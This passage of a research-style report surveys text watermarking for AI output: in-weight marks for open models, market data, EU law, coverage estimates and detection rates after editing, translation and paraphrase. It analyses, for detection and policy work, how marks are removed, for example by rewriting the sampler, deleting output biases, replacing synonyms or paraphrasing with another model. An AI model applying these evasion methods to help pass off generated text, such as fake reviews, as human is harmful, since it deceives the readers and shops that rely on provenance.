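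They also tested whether an outsider without any keys could do this by training a classifier on texts from known users. With a red-green watermark, 16 users and 4,000 training texts from each, the classifier identified the right user 73% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. With only 100 texts from each user, it was right 11.3% of the time. Few people publish thousands of chatbot answers under their own name, so this threat is more realistic for a company or a busy automated account than for our shopper.

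When all the users shared one key, the classifier did no better than chance. Using one key for all customers therefore removes this way of telling them apart, although their subjects and habits may still identify them.

Goedecke's objection that separate keys would produce too many false matches is strong when a provider has to search 100 million accounts, but much weaker when an investigator has a short list of suspects, such as the 16 people who had access to a leaked memo. Aremu and colleagues tested a related case in which the outsider looked for one particular user. The classifier recognised all 100 of that user's texts, but also attributed 48 of 1,500 texts by other people (3.2%) to him. In a collection of 10,000 anonymous posts that included ten of his, it would flag about 320 posts by other people along with the ten. An investigator might use such a result as a lead, but treating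 it as proof would be dangerous.

Goedecke also argued that a company could identify its users more easily by storing every answer. But those answers remain with the provider, whereas a watermark stays in the text wherever someone publishes it. An authority that received the keys and the list of accounts for one investigation, and was allowed to keep them, could trace those accounts' later writing without asking the provider again. Aremu and colleagues therefore want rules on how many users share a key, how long a key stays in use and who may query the detector. They also want developers to report both how well their watermarks survive editing and how accurately they can identify users.

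## Open-weight models and other unmarked sources

A seller of fake reviews can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where no provider can mark its text.

The watermarks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all work in the sampler, the program that picks each token, not in the model's parameters. Christ, Gunn and colleagues point out in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* that anyone who has the code can rewrite the sampler to draw from the original probabilities. They then have the unmarked model at full quality. Often they don't need to rewrite anything. In vLLM, for example, watermarking is off by default.

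Text from open-weight models can still be marked. Many people use these models through a website or a paid service, and the company that runs the service controls the sampler, so it could mark all the text it serves. But its customers could then move to another company that offers the same model without marking the text.

### Putting the mark in the weights

Some researchers have tried to build the mark into a model's parameters, so that an ordinary sampler produces marked text. Christ and Gunn published the first such scheme with a proof that the mark is hard to remove.

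The last layer of a language model gives every token a raw score, which the software converts into a probability. Some models add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score. Christ and colleagues shift each bias by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation ε, and use the list of shifts as the secret key.

Suppose the key adds 0.5 to the score for "grey", subtracts 0.5 from "overcast" and leaves "windy" alone. In the weather sentence, the probability of "grey" rises from 30% to 52% and that of "overcast" falls from 60% to 38%. The key makes the same changes to the scores in every sentence, so the distortion doesn't average out as it does in Aaronson's scheme. The detector adds up the shifts for the tokens in a text, counting each different token once. The total should be near zero for unmarked text and clearly positive for marked text.

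The proof relies on the attacker not knowing how marking changed the model's biases. The biases, one for each of the n tokens in the vocabulary, can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space, and marking moves that point a distance of about ε√n in a secret direction. An attacker who knew the direction could move the point straight back, but in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, almost any direction he guesses will be nearly at right angles to the secret one. Christ and colleagues prove that he would have to move the point nearly √n times as far as the marking did, and a change that large ruins the model.

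They assume that the attacker changes only the biases and has no better estimate of their original values than the marked values. The second assumption fails for many popular models. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenMarkX* that the standard software for LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral omits output biases. A developer would have to add them to carry the mark. An attacker would know that their original values were all zero, and could delete them to recover the unmarked model exactly.

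Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on two older models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, with answers of about 300 tokens. Excluding answers with fewer than 20 different tokens, the detector found the mark in at least 80% of the smaller model's answers when ε was at least 0.5, at false positive rates of both 1% and 5%. But for a weaker mark, at ε = 0.3, the proof guarantees nothing useful until a text has about 125 different tokens, and most of the answers had fewer than 100.

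A simulated attack added random noise to the biases of the larger model. With noise as strong as the mark, the detection rate stayed above 80% when ε was at least 0.6. With noise twice as strong and ε at 1, the detector still found at least half the marked answers, but the text's quality, as scored by another language model, dropped to zero out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text. These experiments don't cover fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts) or merging (combining the parameters of two models), the two changes people commonly make to open models.

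### Teaching a model to write marked text

Another method trains the watermark into the model itself. A "teacher" model writes with a watermarking sampler, and a "student" model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, including the watermark. The developer then publishes only the student. But the student learns the pattern imperfectly. When Xue and colleagues tried this with red-green lists, a marked text from the teacher scored higher than an unmarked text 99% of the time, while a text from the student did so only 84% of the time.

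Their own method, OpenMark, adapts the pattern to what the student can learn. A small network reads the preceding ten words and gives each candidate token a score between −1 and 1, and the teacher favours tokens with high scores. The student and the small network train together, so the scores move towards a pattern the student can reproduce. The easiest pattern to reproduce would be a score of zero for every token, which would leave no mark, so the training penalises scores close to zero. The developer keeps the small network secret and uses it to detect the mark by averaging the scores of the tokens in a text.

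OpenMark is also designed to help the mark survive later changes to the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary text gradually removes the mark because that text contains many tokens the mark makes less likely. Xue and colleagues therefore generate text with the mark reversed and work out how training on it would alter the parameters. They then train the student so that a small change of that kind does little damage to the mark.

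The table gives detection rates for 200-token texts from LLaMA-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Change to the published model | OpenMark | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| Compression to 4 bits per parameter (two methods) | 79% and 91% | 81% and 83% |
| Merging, 10% unmarked model | 78% | 59% |
| Merging, 50% unmarked model | 28% | 14% |
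| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 300 steps | 43% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 1,500 steps | 17% | 8% |

On an unaltered model, this matches the 80% that OpenAI reports for its own watermark at the same length. It lowers quality somewhat. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another model predicts the text, rose from 3.6 to 4.2, but accuracy on four standard tests fell by less than half a percentage point.

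The watermark survives compression, which people use to fit a model onto a smaller computer, but it doesn't survive much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model to make a better mathematics tutor, for example, removes most of the watermark, so the tutor's text would be unmarked even if no one meant to hide anything.

The merging test is harsher than most attackers could manage, because it uses the original unmarked model, which the developer would normally keep private. But if the developer has already published an unmarked version, an attacker can use that. Nobody can recall the unmarked models people have already downloaded, so trained-in marks could raise coverage only as users move to newer models. Developers would also have to want to add these marks, and there is little public evidence that the leading Chinese developers do.

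### How much text comes from open models

There is no good count of how much machine-written text comes from open-weight models. The available figures range from a few per cent to more than two thirds, depending on whose use they measure.

The highest estimates of open-weight use come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between hundreds of models. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that its five most-used models by weekly tokens were all Chinese and open-weight. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts open-weight models' share of tokens there at 69.1% in a recent snapshot. But OpenRouter attracts people looking for alternatives, and TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that it handles only 1–2% of the world's tokens. If both figures are right, open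 models on OpenRouter produce about 1% of all tokens. Open models' total share must be higher, because people also run them on their own machines or through other services.

Business payments suggest much lower use of open models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), which draws on what American firms spend through Ramp, reports that 6.4% of businesses that spend money on AI pay for platforms offering access to many models. Ramp thinks actual use of open models is probably lower, since these platforms also sell closed models. But a firm that runs an open model on its own servers may not show up in the count.

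Ordinary chatbot users mostly go to a few large companies. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* reports estimates of web traffic earlier in 2026 from the analytics firm Similarweb: ChatGPT had 56.7% of visits, Gemini 25.5% and Claude 6.0%. The other 12% went to other chatbots, including the open-weight DeepSeek and the closed Grok.

For our shopper, the chatbot figures are probably the best guide to reviews by real customers, because the tokens that developers buy include a lot of code and intermediate work that no reader sees. But a seller who produces thousands of fake reviews works more like a developer and can easily choose an open model.

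He would lose little by using an open-weight model. The best ones are some months behind the best closed models, which matters for difficult programming or research but hardly for 150 words about a coffee grinder. Ramp has heard from businesses that steer staff away from the most advanced models even for office work, because cheaper ones perform well enough.

### Using an unmarked model for other reasons

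Most of the growth in open models is unrelated to watermarks. According to TBPN Digest, David Heinemeier Hansson, who founded the software company 37signals, had made the open-weight Kimi K2 his everyday model by February 2026, six months before Anthropic announced its mark. The share of AI-spending businesses that paid for multi-model platforms also rose before the announcement, from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June.

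Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) describes these businesses as heavy AI users that add open models to the tools they already use. Their median spending on AI in June was $248 per employee, about 23 times the median for all businesses that spend on AI, and 96.4% of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp suggests that cheaper models let them do more with AI. Unmarked text from one of these firms would not show that it wanted to hide anything.

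People with access to both marked and unmarked models can easily evade marks. An employee who normally uses Claude could write one sensitive document with the open model his company already pays for. This wouldn't show up in subscription or market-share figures, because he would still be an Anthropic customer.

### Whether marks drive customers away

OpenAI held back its first watermark because it feared losing customers to a rival that didn't mark its text. In April 2023, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users told OpenAI they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark and a rival didn't. *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT* (Willison, 2024) quotes another result from that month, that 69% of users surveyed believed technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations. Some of the resistance may therefore have come from honest people, who might accept a watermark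 with a very low false positive rate.

The 30% figure is a weak guide to behaviour, since people were predicting their response to a hypothetical product, and using ChatGPT less isn't the same as leaving it. Gemini offers a rough test of actual behaviour. Google has marked its text since 2024, and over the year that The Decoder describes, Gemini's share of visits rose from 6% to 25% while ChatGPT's fell from 77% to 57%. The Decoder attributes Gemini's rise largely to Google's promotion of it on Android phones. Few users seem to have noticed the mark, and Aaronson says that Google heavily restricted who could test for it. Evidently, a provider can mark its text without losing customers when hardly anyone knows about the mark or checks for it.

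Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 tested how users react when they do know about a watermark. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) relays a Business Insider story about dozens of people who posted that they had cancelled. Some of the four users Business Insider interviewed worried about how clients, employers or institutions would react to a mark in their work. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* reports that some users admitted they didn't want clients or teachers to detect their use of AI. A few switched to other providers, as the sceptics had predicted. Komersant's *Paying users are abandoning Anthropic Claude due to the appearance of “watermarks”* mentions one customer who left for the coding tool Cursor and for Grok, and another who turned to Chinese providers.

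Anthropic told Business Insider that cancellations had not risen overall, and payment data are broadly consistent with that. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July and 43.8% in August. The increase of 0.34 percentage points was much smaller than the increases of 1.1 points in July and 1.4 points in June, so the watermark might have deterred some new customers. But if businesses had been leaving for ChatGPT, which wasn't yet marking its text, OpenAI's share should have risen by more than the 0.09 points it gained that month. Ramp also observed slower growth in AI adoption generally.

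These figures could easily miss a smaller effect. Anthropic made its announcement halfway through the month and was still adding the mark to older models. Ramp counts a business as a customer even if its staff have begun to use Claude less. Ramp's data also leave out students and many freelancers, who have more reason than most businesses to fear a detector. Later figures in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) show that total AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October, but a total can't show who switched providers.

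### What a common legal duty changes

Marking text burdens the provider and mostly benefits others. If a shop catches a fake review because Claude's text carries a mark, the shop and its customers gain, while Anthropic gets the complaints. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) makes this point about text that passes between organisations, and adds that the provider is worse off if its users can move to an unmarked competitor. *Position* names competitive risk as one of three barriers to adoption and concludes that a text watermark meant only to prevent misuse offers providers modest benefits.

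In Europe, a law that binds all the large providers removes much of the competitive risk of marking text, because customers now gain little by switching among the main closed chatbots. Elsewhere, a provider that marks its text can still lose customers to one that doesn't. An American who dislikes Claude's watermark can switch to ChatGPT, whose text OpenAI marks by default only for users in the EU, without learning anything about open models.

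The law does less about the open models themselves. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its requirements, but not from the duty to mark AI-generated text in Article 50. That duty falls on whoever provides an AI system, such as a chatbot or a writing app, and it isn't clear that just publishing a model's parameters counts as providing one. It's harder to say whether the duty covers services that sell bare access to an open model for customers to build on.

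Our seller might himself count as a provider, because the Act's definition can include a business that sets up a system for its own use. The law would then require him to mark his own fake reviews. Edwards's comparison with spam labels fits here, since only the person who wants to deceive can apply the mark.

A shared duty to mark AI text may make open models more attractive to European customers who care enough about avoiding marks, because it leaves them fewer unmarked alternatives. It gives no such reason to choose open models to people who don't mind the mark.

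*Position* proposes a way to mark text without relying on the provider. A teacher hides an instruction in an assignment, and a student who pastes the assignment into a chatbot gets an answer with a pattern that the teacher can test for. Because the instruction is part of the prompt, the method should also work with an open model that follows the instruction. A student can avoid the mark by retyping the question. The method also doesn't help a shop, which can't put instructions into a seller's prompts.

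### Calculating coverage

The traceable share of machine text is the product of three numbers. Suppose 70% of machine text comes from companies that mark text, those companies mark 60% of what they produce, and detectors find 80% of the marks. Then 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% of machine text starts out marked, and 0.42 × 0.80 ≈ 34% is traceable.

Real figures can replace some of these inputs. If every visit in Similarweb's estimates produced the same amount of text, 88% of chatbot text would come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All the text from Gemini and Claude, 31.5% of the total, would be marked. No good figure exists for the share of ChatGPT's text that goes to eligible EU users, so the table keeps the one sixth assumed earlier. The detection rate is again OpenAI's 80% for short, unedited passages.

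| Case | From companies that mark | Marks on | Starts marked | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 70% | 60% | 42% | 34% |
| Chatbot visits, ChatGPT marked for EU users | 88% | 46% | 41% | 33% |
| Chatbot visits, ChatGPT marked everywhere | 88% | 100% | 88% | 71% |
| OpenRouter, if every closed model were marked | 31% | 100% | 31% | 25% |

The second row happens to be close to the invented example, but it is only a rough estimate. A chatbot visit may produce one sentence or a whole report, and the web figures leave out phone apps and the many products built on these companies' models. OpenAI leaves marking off by default for those products, so true coverage is probably lower. The last column also assumes that whoever checks a text can use all three companies' detectors, which hardly anyone can.

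Among chatbot users, the main source of unmarked text at present is ChatGPT, not open models. By this estimate, its unmarked text makes up 47% of the total, four times as much as the text from all the smaller chatbots, open and closed, combined. OpenAI could get most of the unmarked text marked by changing a default. On OpenRouter, open models are the main source, and more than two thirds of the tokens would remain unmarked even if every closed provider fully complied.

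An estimate of what share of machine-written text is traceable can also help measure the total amount. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) proposes using watermarks to monitor how much synthetic content is in circulation, without trying to identify individuals. Employees, for instance, would have less reason to oppose marks that couldn't expose them. If a shop found marks in 500 of its 10,000 reviews, after allowing for false positives, and a third of machine-written reviews were traceable, it could estimate that machines wrote about 1,500. The estimate would be 2,000 if the traceable share were 25%, and about 700 if it were 71%.

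## How well marked text is traced after ordinary use

The estimates of traceable text assumed a detection rate of 80%, which OpenAI measured on unedited passages. But people edit chatbot text even when they aren't trying to hide where it came from. A customer may shorten a chatbot's review of her coffee grinder to fit the shop's form, replace a word she would never use, or add a sentence about the grinder's noise.

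### Short passages

OpenAI's 80% detection rate was for 200-token psychology passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports a detection rate of about 95% at 400 tokens.

Many reviews and most social media posts are shorter than 200 tokens. A test with a 1% false positive rate flags texts that score at least 2.33 standard deviations above chance, so to catch 80% of marked 200-token passages, their average score must be about 3.2. That average grows with the square root of the length. At 100 tokens it falls to 2.2, and the detector would find slightly less than half of the marked texts. At 50 tokens, or under 40 words, it would find less than a quarter. The square-root rule is approximate. It predicts 98% detection at 400 tokens, where OpenAI measured 95%, probably because even some long passages give the model little choice of words.

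Results also depend on the model that wrote the text. In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues at Meta (2026) compared their watermark with several others. OpenAI had not published textGrain's code, so the Meta team wrote its own version. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B answered everyday questions in up to 200 tokens, with each watermark set to leave the answers equally varied. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's, the detectors found textGrain and SynthID-Text in 89% of the answers and TextSeal2 in 91%. These detection rates are higher than OpenAI's for its own product, perhaps because a small open model has more freedom in its choice of words than the models behind ChatGPT.

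A mark can also weaken before the user receives the text. Providers can speed up a large model through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. In Meta's tests, the small model drafted eight tokens per round. The large model kept the drafts that fitted its own probabilities, then added one token. A round yielded 2.74 tokens on average, so these added tokens made up 37% of the text. With most of the watermarks, the sampler used a second key for many of the added tokens. The detector cannot determine which key applies to which token, which dilutes the signal.

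With this shortcut switched on, detection of SynthID-Text in 200-token answers fell from 89% to 50%, and detection of textGrain fell to 67%. OpenAI's method of combining textGrain with speculative decoding kept textGrain's detection rate at 84% but produced 5% fewer tokens per round. TextSeal2, which Sander and colleagues designed for this problem, stayed at 89%. A shopper's chance of tracing an unedited review may therefore depend on how the provider generates its text.

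### Facts, mathematics and code

A mark is harder to detect in text that can be worded in only a few ways. A chatbot can praise a grinder in many ways, for example, but it has few ways to state the width of the burrs. Text with half as much signal per token must be four times as long to be equally detectable, so a list of specifications or dates may need to be very long.

OpenAI's detector did worse on mathematics, and Meta's experiments indicate roughly how much worse. The models solved problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, with speculative decoding switched on. After 2,048 tokens, about 1,500 words, the detector found textGrain in 38% of the solutions when it used OpenAI's own method, and TextSeal2 in 41%. It found the other watermarks in 7% to 22%. All these results are at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

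Marks were easier to detect in code than in mathematics, but much harder to detect than in prose. On 500 short Python exercises, without speculative decoding, the detectors found textGrain in 46% of answers and SynthID-Text in 50% at 256 tokens. The best of the five methods reached 59%. Aaronson and his reader disagreed about how much choice code offers, and both were partly right. Even short programs contain enough open choices to carry a mark, but a detector misses the mark in about half of them.

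Repetition is part of the reason. When the models reasoned at length about the programming exercises, 34% of token positions followed a three-token sequence that had already occurred, compared with 16% for everyday questions. The sampler usually leaves such positions unmarked, so they add nothing to the signal. Ordinary programming then weakens the signal further. For example, when a programmer renames a variable, her editor changes it throughout the file.

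*HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) presents two watermarks designed for text with little entropy, such as code. But *EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues) tested eight watermarking methods on seven tasks at three levels of entropy and found that they struggled to perform consistently across the levels. A detection rate measured on essays is therefore a poor guide to the rate for computer programs.

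### Light editing

Replacing words with synonyms can make marked text much harder to detect. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article by 樊晓丽 (Fan Xiaoli, 2026) for a Chinese science newspaper, gives OpenAI's figures for passages of 400 tokens. The detector found 92% of them before editing, 66% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and 17% after they replaced 25%.

A simple model explains the steep fall. Suppose the detector tests each token using that token and the four before it. Changing one token then disrupts its own test and the next four. If someone changes 25% of the tokens at random, a test still works only if all five of its tokens are unchanged. The probability of that is 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%, so about three quarters of the signal is lost.

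The same reasoning gives rough detection rates. A detection rate of 92% means the average unedited passage scores about 3.7 standard deviations above chance. Multiplying that score by the share of tests that survive editing gives the edited passage's score. The table compares the results with OpenAI's measurements.

| Words replaced | Measured by OpenAI | Model with three-token tests | Model with five-token tests |
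|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 10% | 66% | 65% | 45% |
| 25% | 17% | 23% | 7% |

The model only illustrates the mechanism and does not describe textGrain. A synonym can take up several tokens, and nobody chooses which words to replace purely at random.

Detection also depends on where the changes fall. Suppose an editor rewrites one 100-token paragraph of a 400-token text. With five-token tests, this spoils only the tests in that paragraph and the four just after it, so about 74% of the tests survive. The model predicts that the detector would still find the mark about two times in three. If the same number of changes were scattered through the text, the predicted detection rate would fall to 7%. Replacing the opening of a chatbot's answer therefore weakens the mark much less than changing a word or two in every sentence.

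*Look It Up* (2026) describes a watermark that hides a message in a short text. The detector reads the message by finding the closest match in a codebook. The message survived fairly well when the researchers deleted words or paraphrased lightly, changing 10% of the tokens, but inserted words led the detector to the wrong message more often. A watermark based on short windows tolerates an insertion better, because the new word affects only the next few tests.

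A longer text can make up for some of the loss. By the square-root rule, a text with 10% of its words replaced would need about 540 tokens (400 words) for an 80% chance of detection. With 25% replaced, it would need about 2,100 tokens (1,600 words). A long article could therefore remain traceable after editing that would make a short review untraceable.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee analysed this trade-off in very long texts. They let the share of tokens that still carry the mark shrink as n<sup>−p</sup>, where n is the length of the text, and the chance that the model picks a token other than the most likely one shrink as n<sup>−q</sup>. With a fixed number of columns in its table of random scores, textGrain remains detectable when p + q is below ½, while Aaronson's scheme remains detectable when 2p + q is below 1.

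If the model always has plenty of choice, q is 0 and both conditions require p to be below ½. In a text of 10,000 tokens, this means about 100 marked tokens must survive. If the most likely token has a probability of about 90% at each step, q is ¼. Aaronson's scheme then needs about 320 surviving tokens and textGrain about 1,000. These numbers ignore constant factors, so they show only how the requirements grow.

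A designer could use shorter windows to make a mark more resistant to editing, but then the same contexts recur more often and more tokens go unmarked. That resistance also creates a security risk. In *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, Puccetti (2026) observes that if a mark survives heavy editing, somebody can change a text's meaning and leave the provider's mark in place.

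Sander and colleagues suggest combining keys that use windows of different lengths. Edits disrupt longer windows more often, so the detector could compare the signals to estimate how much someone has edited the text. For example, if 25% of the tokens changed at random, 56% of the tests that span two tokens would remain intact, but only 24% of those that span five.

### Mixing with human writing

The United Nations University quotes Anthropic's warning that its mark may not survive in text "mixed into other writing". Even when the marked words are unchanged, the surrounding human text adds noise to the total detection score.

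Suppose a student submits a 1,600-token essay (1,200 words) that includes one 200-token paragraph pasted from ChatGPT. If textGrain works as well on that paragraph as on psychology, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the paragraph on its own. In the whole essay, the signal is the same size but the noise is √8 times as large, so the average score falls from 3.2 standard deviations to 1.1. The detector would then find the mark only about 11% of the time.

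A detector can instead search the essay for marked stretches by testing overlapping windows of several lengths, as Sander and colleagues describe. If the shortest window is 100 tokens, this essay needs about 64 tests. To keep the false positive rate for the whole essay at 1%, each test has to be 64 times as strict, which raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.6 standard deviations. If one of the windows lines up with the pasted paragraph, the detector catches the paragraph about a third of the time. A teacher who already suspected the paragraph and tested only that would still have the 80% chance of catching it.

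Searching for marked passages works worst when marked and unmarked text alternate from phrase to phrase. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) addresses this case, in which the surviving marked tokens may be few, scattered and unequal in strength. It aims to identify which positions still provide evidence of the mark, so that a reader could see more than a single score for the document.

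A detector would give nearly the same score to two texts even if Claude chose three quarters of the words in one and one quarter in the other. In the first case, Claude writes a text and a person replaces a quarter of the words, scattered throughout. With five-token tests, about 24% of the signal remains. In the second, a person writes a text and Claude corrects it, changing a quarter of the words. Claude writes out the whole text again, but it has almost no choice about the words it copies, so only the changed quarter carries a signal. If Claude had as much choice as usual in making those changes, the text carries about 25% of the full signal. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, told Fan that a watermark cannot measure how much of a text is AI-generated.

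### Translation and rewriting by a second model

A translation made with a tool that leaves no mark has new tokens throughout, so the chatbot's mark disappears. In 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier watermark had this weakness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's detector worked after light paraphrasing but performed poorly after translation or rewriting by another model.

It therefore matters whether the text is translated after it is generated. If a Portuguese customer asks Claude to write a review in English, the review she posts is marked. If she asks for it in Portuguese, the review she posts is also marked, but the shop may show its English-speaking customers an automatic translation without the mark, so it would have to test the original to find it.

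Even text that is never translated may need settings tuned for its language. Li Xiang told Fan that textGrain's method can work in any language, but settings tuned on English can't simply be used for Chinese. The 80% and 95% rates don't show how well the detector works for a reviewer who writes in Chinese.

Rewriting a text in the same language can preserve more of the original wording than translating it. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested their red-green list watermark on text that people had thoroughly paraphrased. The detector needed an average of about 800 tokens, or 600 words, to find the mark at a false positive rate of one in 100,000. People who reword heavily still keep some of the original phrases, and a long text can contain enough of them to reveal the mark. When other language models did the paraphrasing, a marked text of 200 tokens still scored higher than an unmarked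 one more than 85% of the time.

Newer results look much worse. Sander and colleagues found that paraphrasing by a language model removed almost every watermark they tested. This result is closer to the earlier finding than it seems. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of equal width, an 85% chance that a marked text scores higher than an unmarked one corresponds to a detection rate of only about 20% at a 1% false positive rate, and about 5% at 0.1%. Red-green lists can also leave a stronger mark than the methods providers now use.

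A person can rewrite text this way without trying to hide anything. Someone might draft a cover letter in ChatGPT and ask Claude to make it friendlier. Claude's version will carry Claude's mark but little or none of ChatGPT's, so an employer with only OpenAI's detector would probably find nothing.

### Classifiers on the same kinds of text

Classifiers can detect machine-written text without an unbroken run of the model's original tokens. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), by the University of Chicago economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, compared three commercial classifiers and an open-source one on human-written and machine-written passages of different kinds and lengths. Pangram, one of the commercial classifiers, made almost no false positives or false negatives, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. It was the only one that could keep its false positive rate at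 or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. The open-source classifier did much worse than the commercial ones.

Pangram did far better on very short texts than a watermark would be expected to. By the square-root rule, textGrain's detector would find fewer than half of marked 50-word passages, even at a false positive rate of 1%. The comparison supports Goedecke's view that classifiers already catch most of the careless text that a watermark would. But Jabarian and Imas tested text from models available in 2025, and newer chatbots may write differently.

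Researchers have found that combining classifiers and watermark detectors can detect more machine-written text than either does alone. The easiest way is to add their scores, which can flag a text that neither test would flag by itself. Suppose each test gives machine-written texts an average score of 2 standard deviations above chance, and their errors are independent. At a 1% false positive rate, each test alone finds about 37% of the texts. The sum of the two scores averages 4, while its noise grows only by a factor of √2, so the combined score averages 2.8 standard deviations above chance and finds about 69% of the texts.

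Once a classifier's score is added to the watermark score, the designer has to estimate the false positive rate from samples of human writing instead of calculating it in advance. Those samples may not resemble the texts she later tests. *AdaDetectGPT* (2025) tries to provide statistical guarantees for detecting unmarked machine text, which would make the combined score easier to trust.

A detector can also use a second language model to read the watermark better. In Meta's tests, this model estimated how much choice there had been at each word, and the detector gave words with the most choice ten times the weight of those with the least. This raised detection in 200-token answers by 4 to 23 percentage points, depending on the watermark and the conditions. Without speculative decoding, textGrain's detection rate was 74% at 100 tokens and 97% at 200, still at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

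The French company Mistral takes a similar approach in the detector it announced on 2 December. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* gives detection rates of 91–95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Improvements like these don't require users to do anything. A better detector can also find marks in text already published, if it works with the old watermark, but the detector can't recover a signal that editing has removed.

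Puccetti recommends watermarks and metadata for general-purpose chatbots, with classifiers and provider logs as possible additions. He expects schools to use closed AI systems whose logs teachers can read. A teacher could then compare even a heavily edited essay with what the chatbot wrote, but the logs would cover only the school's own system.

### Posts, reviews, essays and articles

The next table estimates how often a detector would find a watermark like textGrain in everyday prose at a 1% false positive rate. OpenAI measured the unedited rate for the review and all three rates for the long review. The others are rough estimates that scale OpenAI's results by the square root of the text's length. They assume that the replaced words are scattered and the detector tests the whole text. The highest rates are probably slight overestimates.

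| Text | Unedited | 10% of words replaced | 25% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media post, 50 tokens | about 20% | about 10% | about 3% |
| Review, 200 tokens | 80% | about 35% | about 10% |
| Long review, 400 tokens | 92% | 66% | 17% |
| News article, 800 tokens | over 99% | about 95% | about 35% |
| Student essay, 1,600 tokens | over 99% | over 99% | about 65% |

If a chatbot marks its text by default, essays and articles that people paste whole from it are traceable, even after light editing. A student who copies only one paragraph is much harder to catch. Programming exercises and mathematics homework would often go undetected even if the student changed nothing.

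Single posts stay mostly untraceable, but testing many posts from one account together can make the mark easier to find. A shop could join ten 50-token reviews from the same account and test them as one text. If the same chatbot wrote them all and nobody edited them, the detector would find the mark about 95% of the time, compared with about 20% for each review alone. This could expose a seller who generates reviews in bulk and leaves the mark in, but it would do little to catch a customer who posts once a year.

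How often a single review of our shopper's length can be traced depends on how people edit, which nobody has measured well. Suppose half of the customers who use a chatbot post its answer unchanged, 30% replace a tenth of the words and 20% replace a quarter. The detection rate for marked reviews would then be about 53% instead of 80%. If 41% of machine-written reviews start out marked, as in the earlier estimate based on chatbot visits, about 22% would be traceable instead of 33%. Customers who changed nothing would have posted about three quarters of the reviews the shop detected, but only half of the reviews that started out marked.

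## Whether people who want to hide AI use make the effort

A student who wants to hide that a chatbot wrote his essay may be able to remove the mark but not bother. There is little dispute that people can remove these marks. Aaronson accepts that anyone can remove a watermark like his or Claude's "with a little extra work". Researchers have also asked whether it is possible to design a watermark that no one can remove.

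### Why no watermark can be permanent

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark resists only certain kinds of change, and at the least it survives copying and pasting. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if an attacker can do two things:

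1. He can judge quality, meaning he can tell whether a changed answer is at least as good as the original.
2. He can make small random changes that fairly often leave the quality intact, and a long enough series of these changes can turn any good answer into any other.

The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the text is no worse, and repeats. The changes don't have to preserve the meaning, because a student, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade.

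After enough changes, the text no longer depends on the starting text, and so no longer depends on the secret key, which influenced only the starting text. A detector that wrongly flags at most 1% of unmarked texts will therefore flag the final text at most 1% of the time. The proof covers every possible watermark, and the attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

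A toy example shows how the signal fades. Suppose a student's essay has 200 places where either of two words would do equally well, and each change picks one of these places at random and tosses a coin for the word. After 200 changes, about 37% of the places are still untouched. After 600, about 5% are, and after 1,000, only about one place is left. The essay has 2<sup>200</sup> possible versions, but about a thousand changes are enough to produce what is practically a random one.

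Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on three watermarks in text from Llama 2, a small open-weight model. With red-green lists, the average detection score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above chance to 1.6, well below the 2.33 needed to flag text at a 1% false positive rate. The scores for the other two watermarks fell to 1.5 and 0.7. Where the attack succeeded, GPT-4 only slightly preferred the original texts.

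When a prompt has only one good answer, such as a sum in a fixed format, the attacker can't change the answer and the provider can't mark it.

### What removal costs

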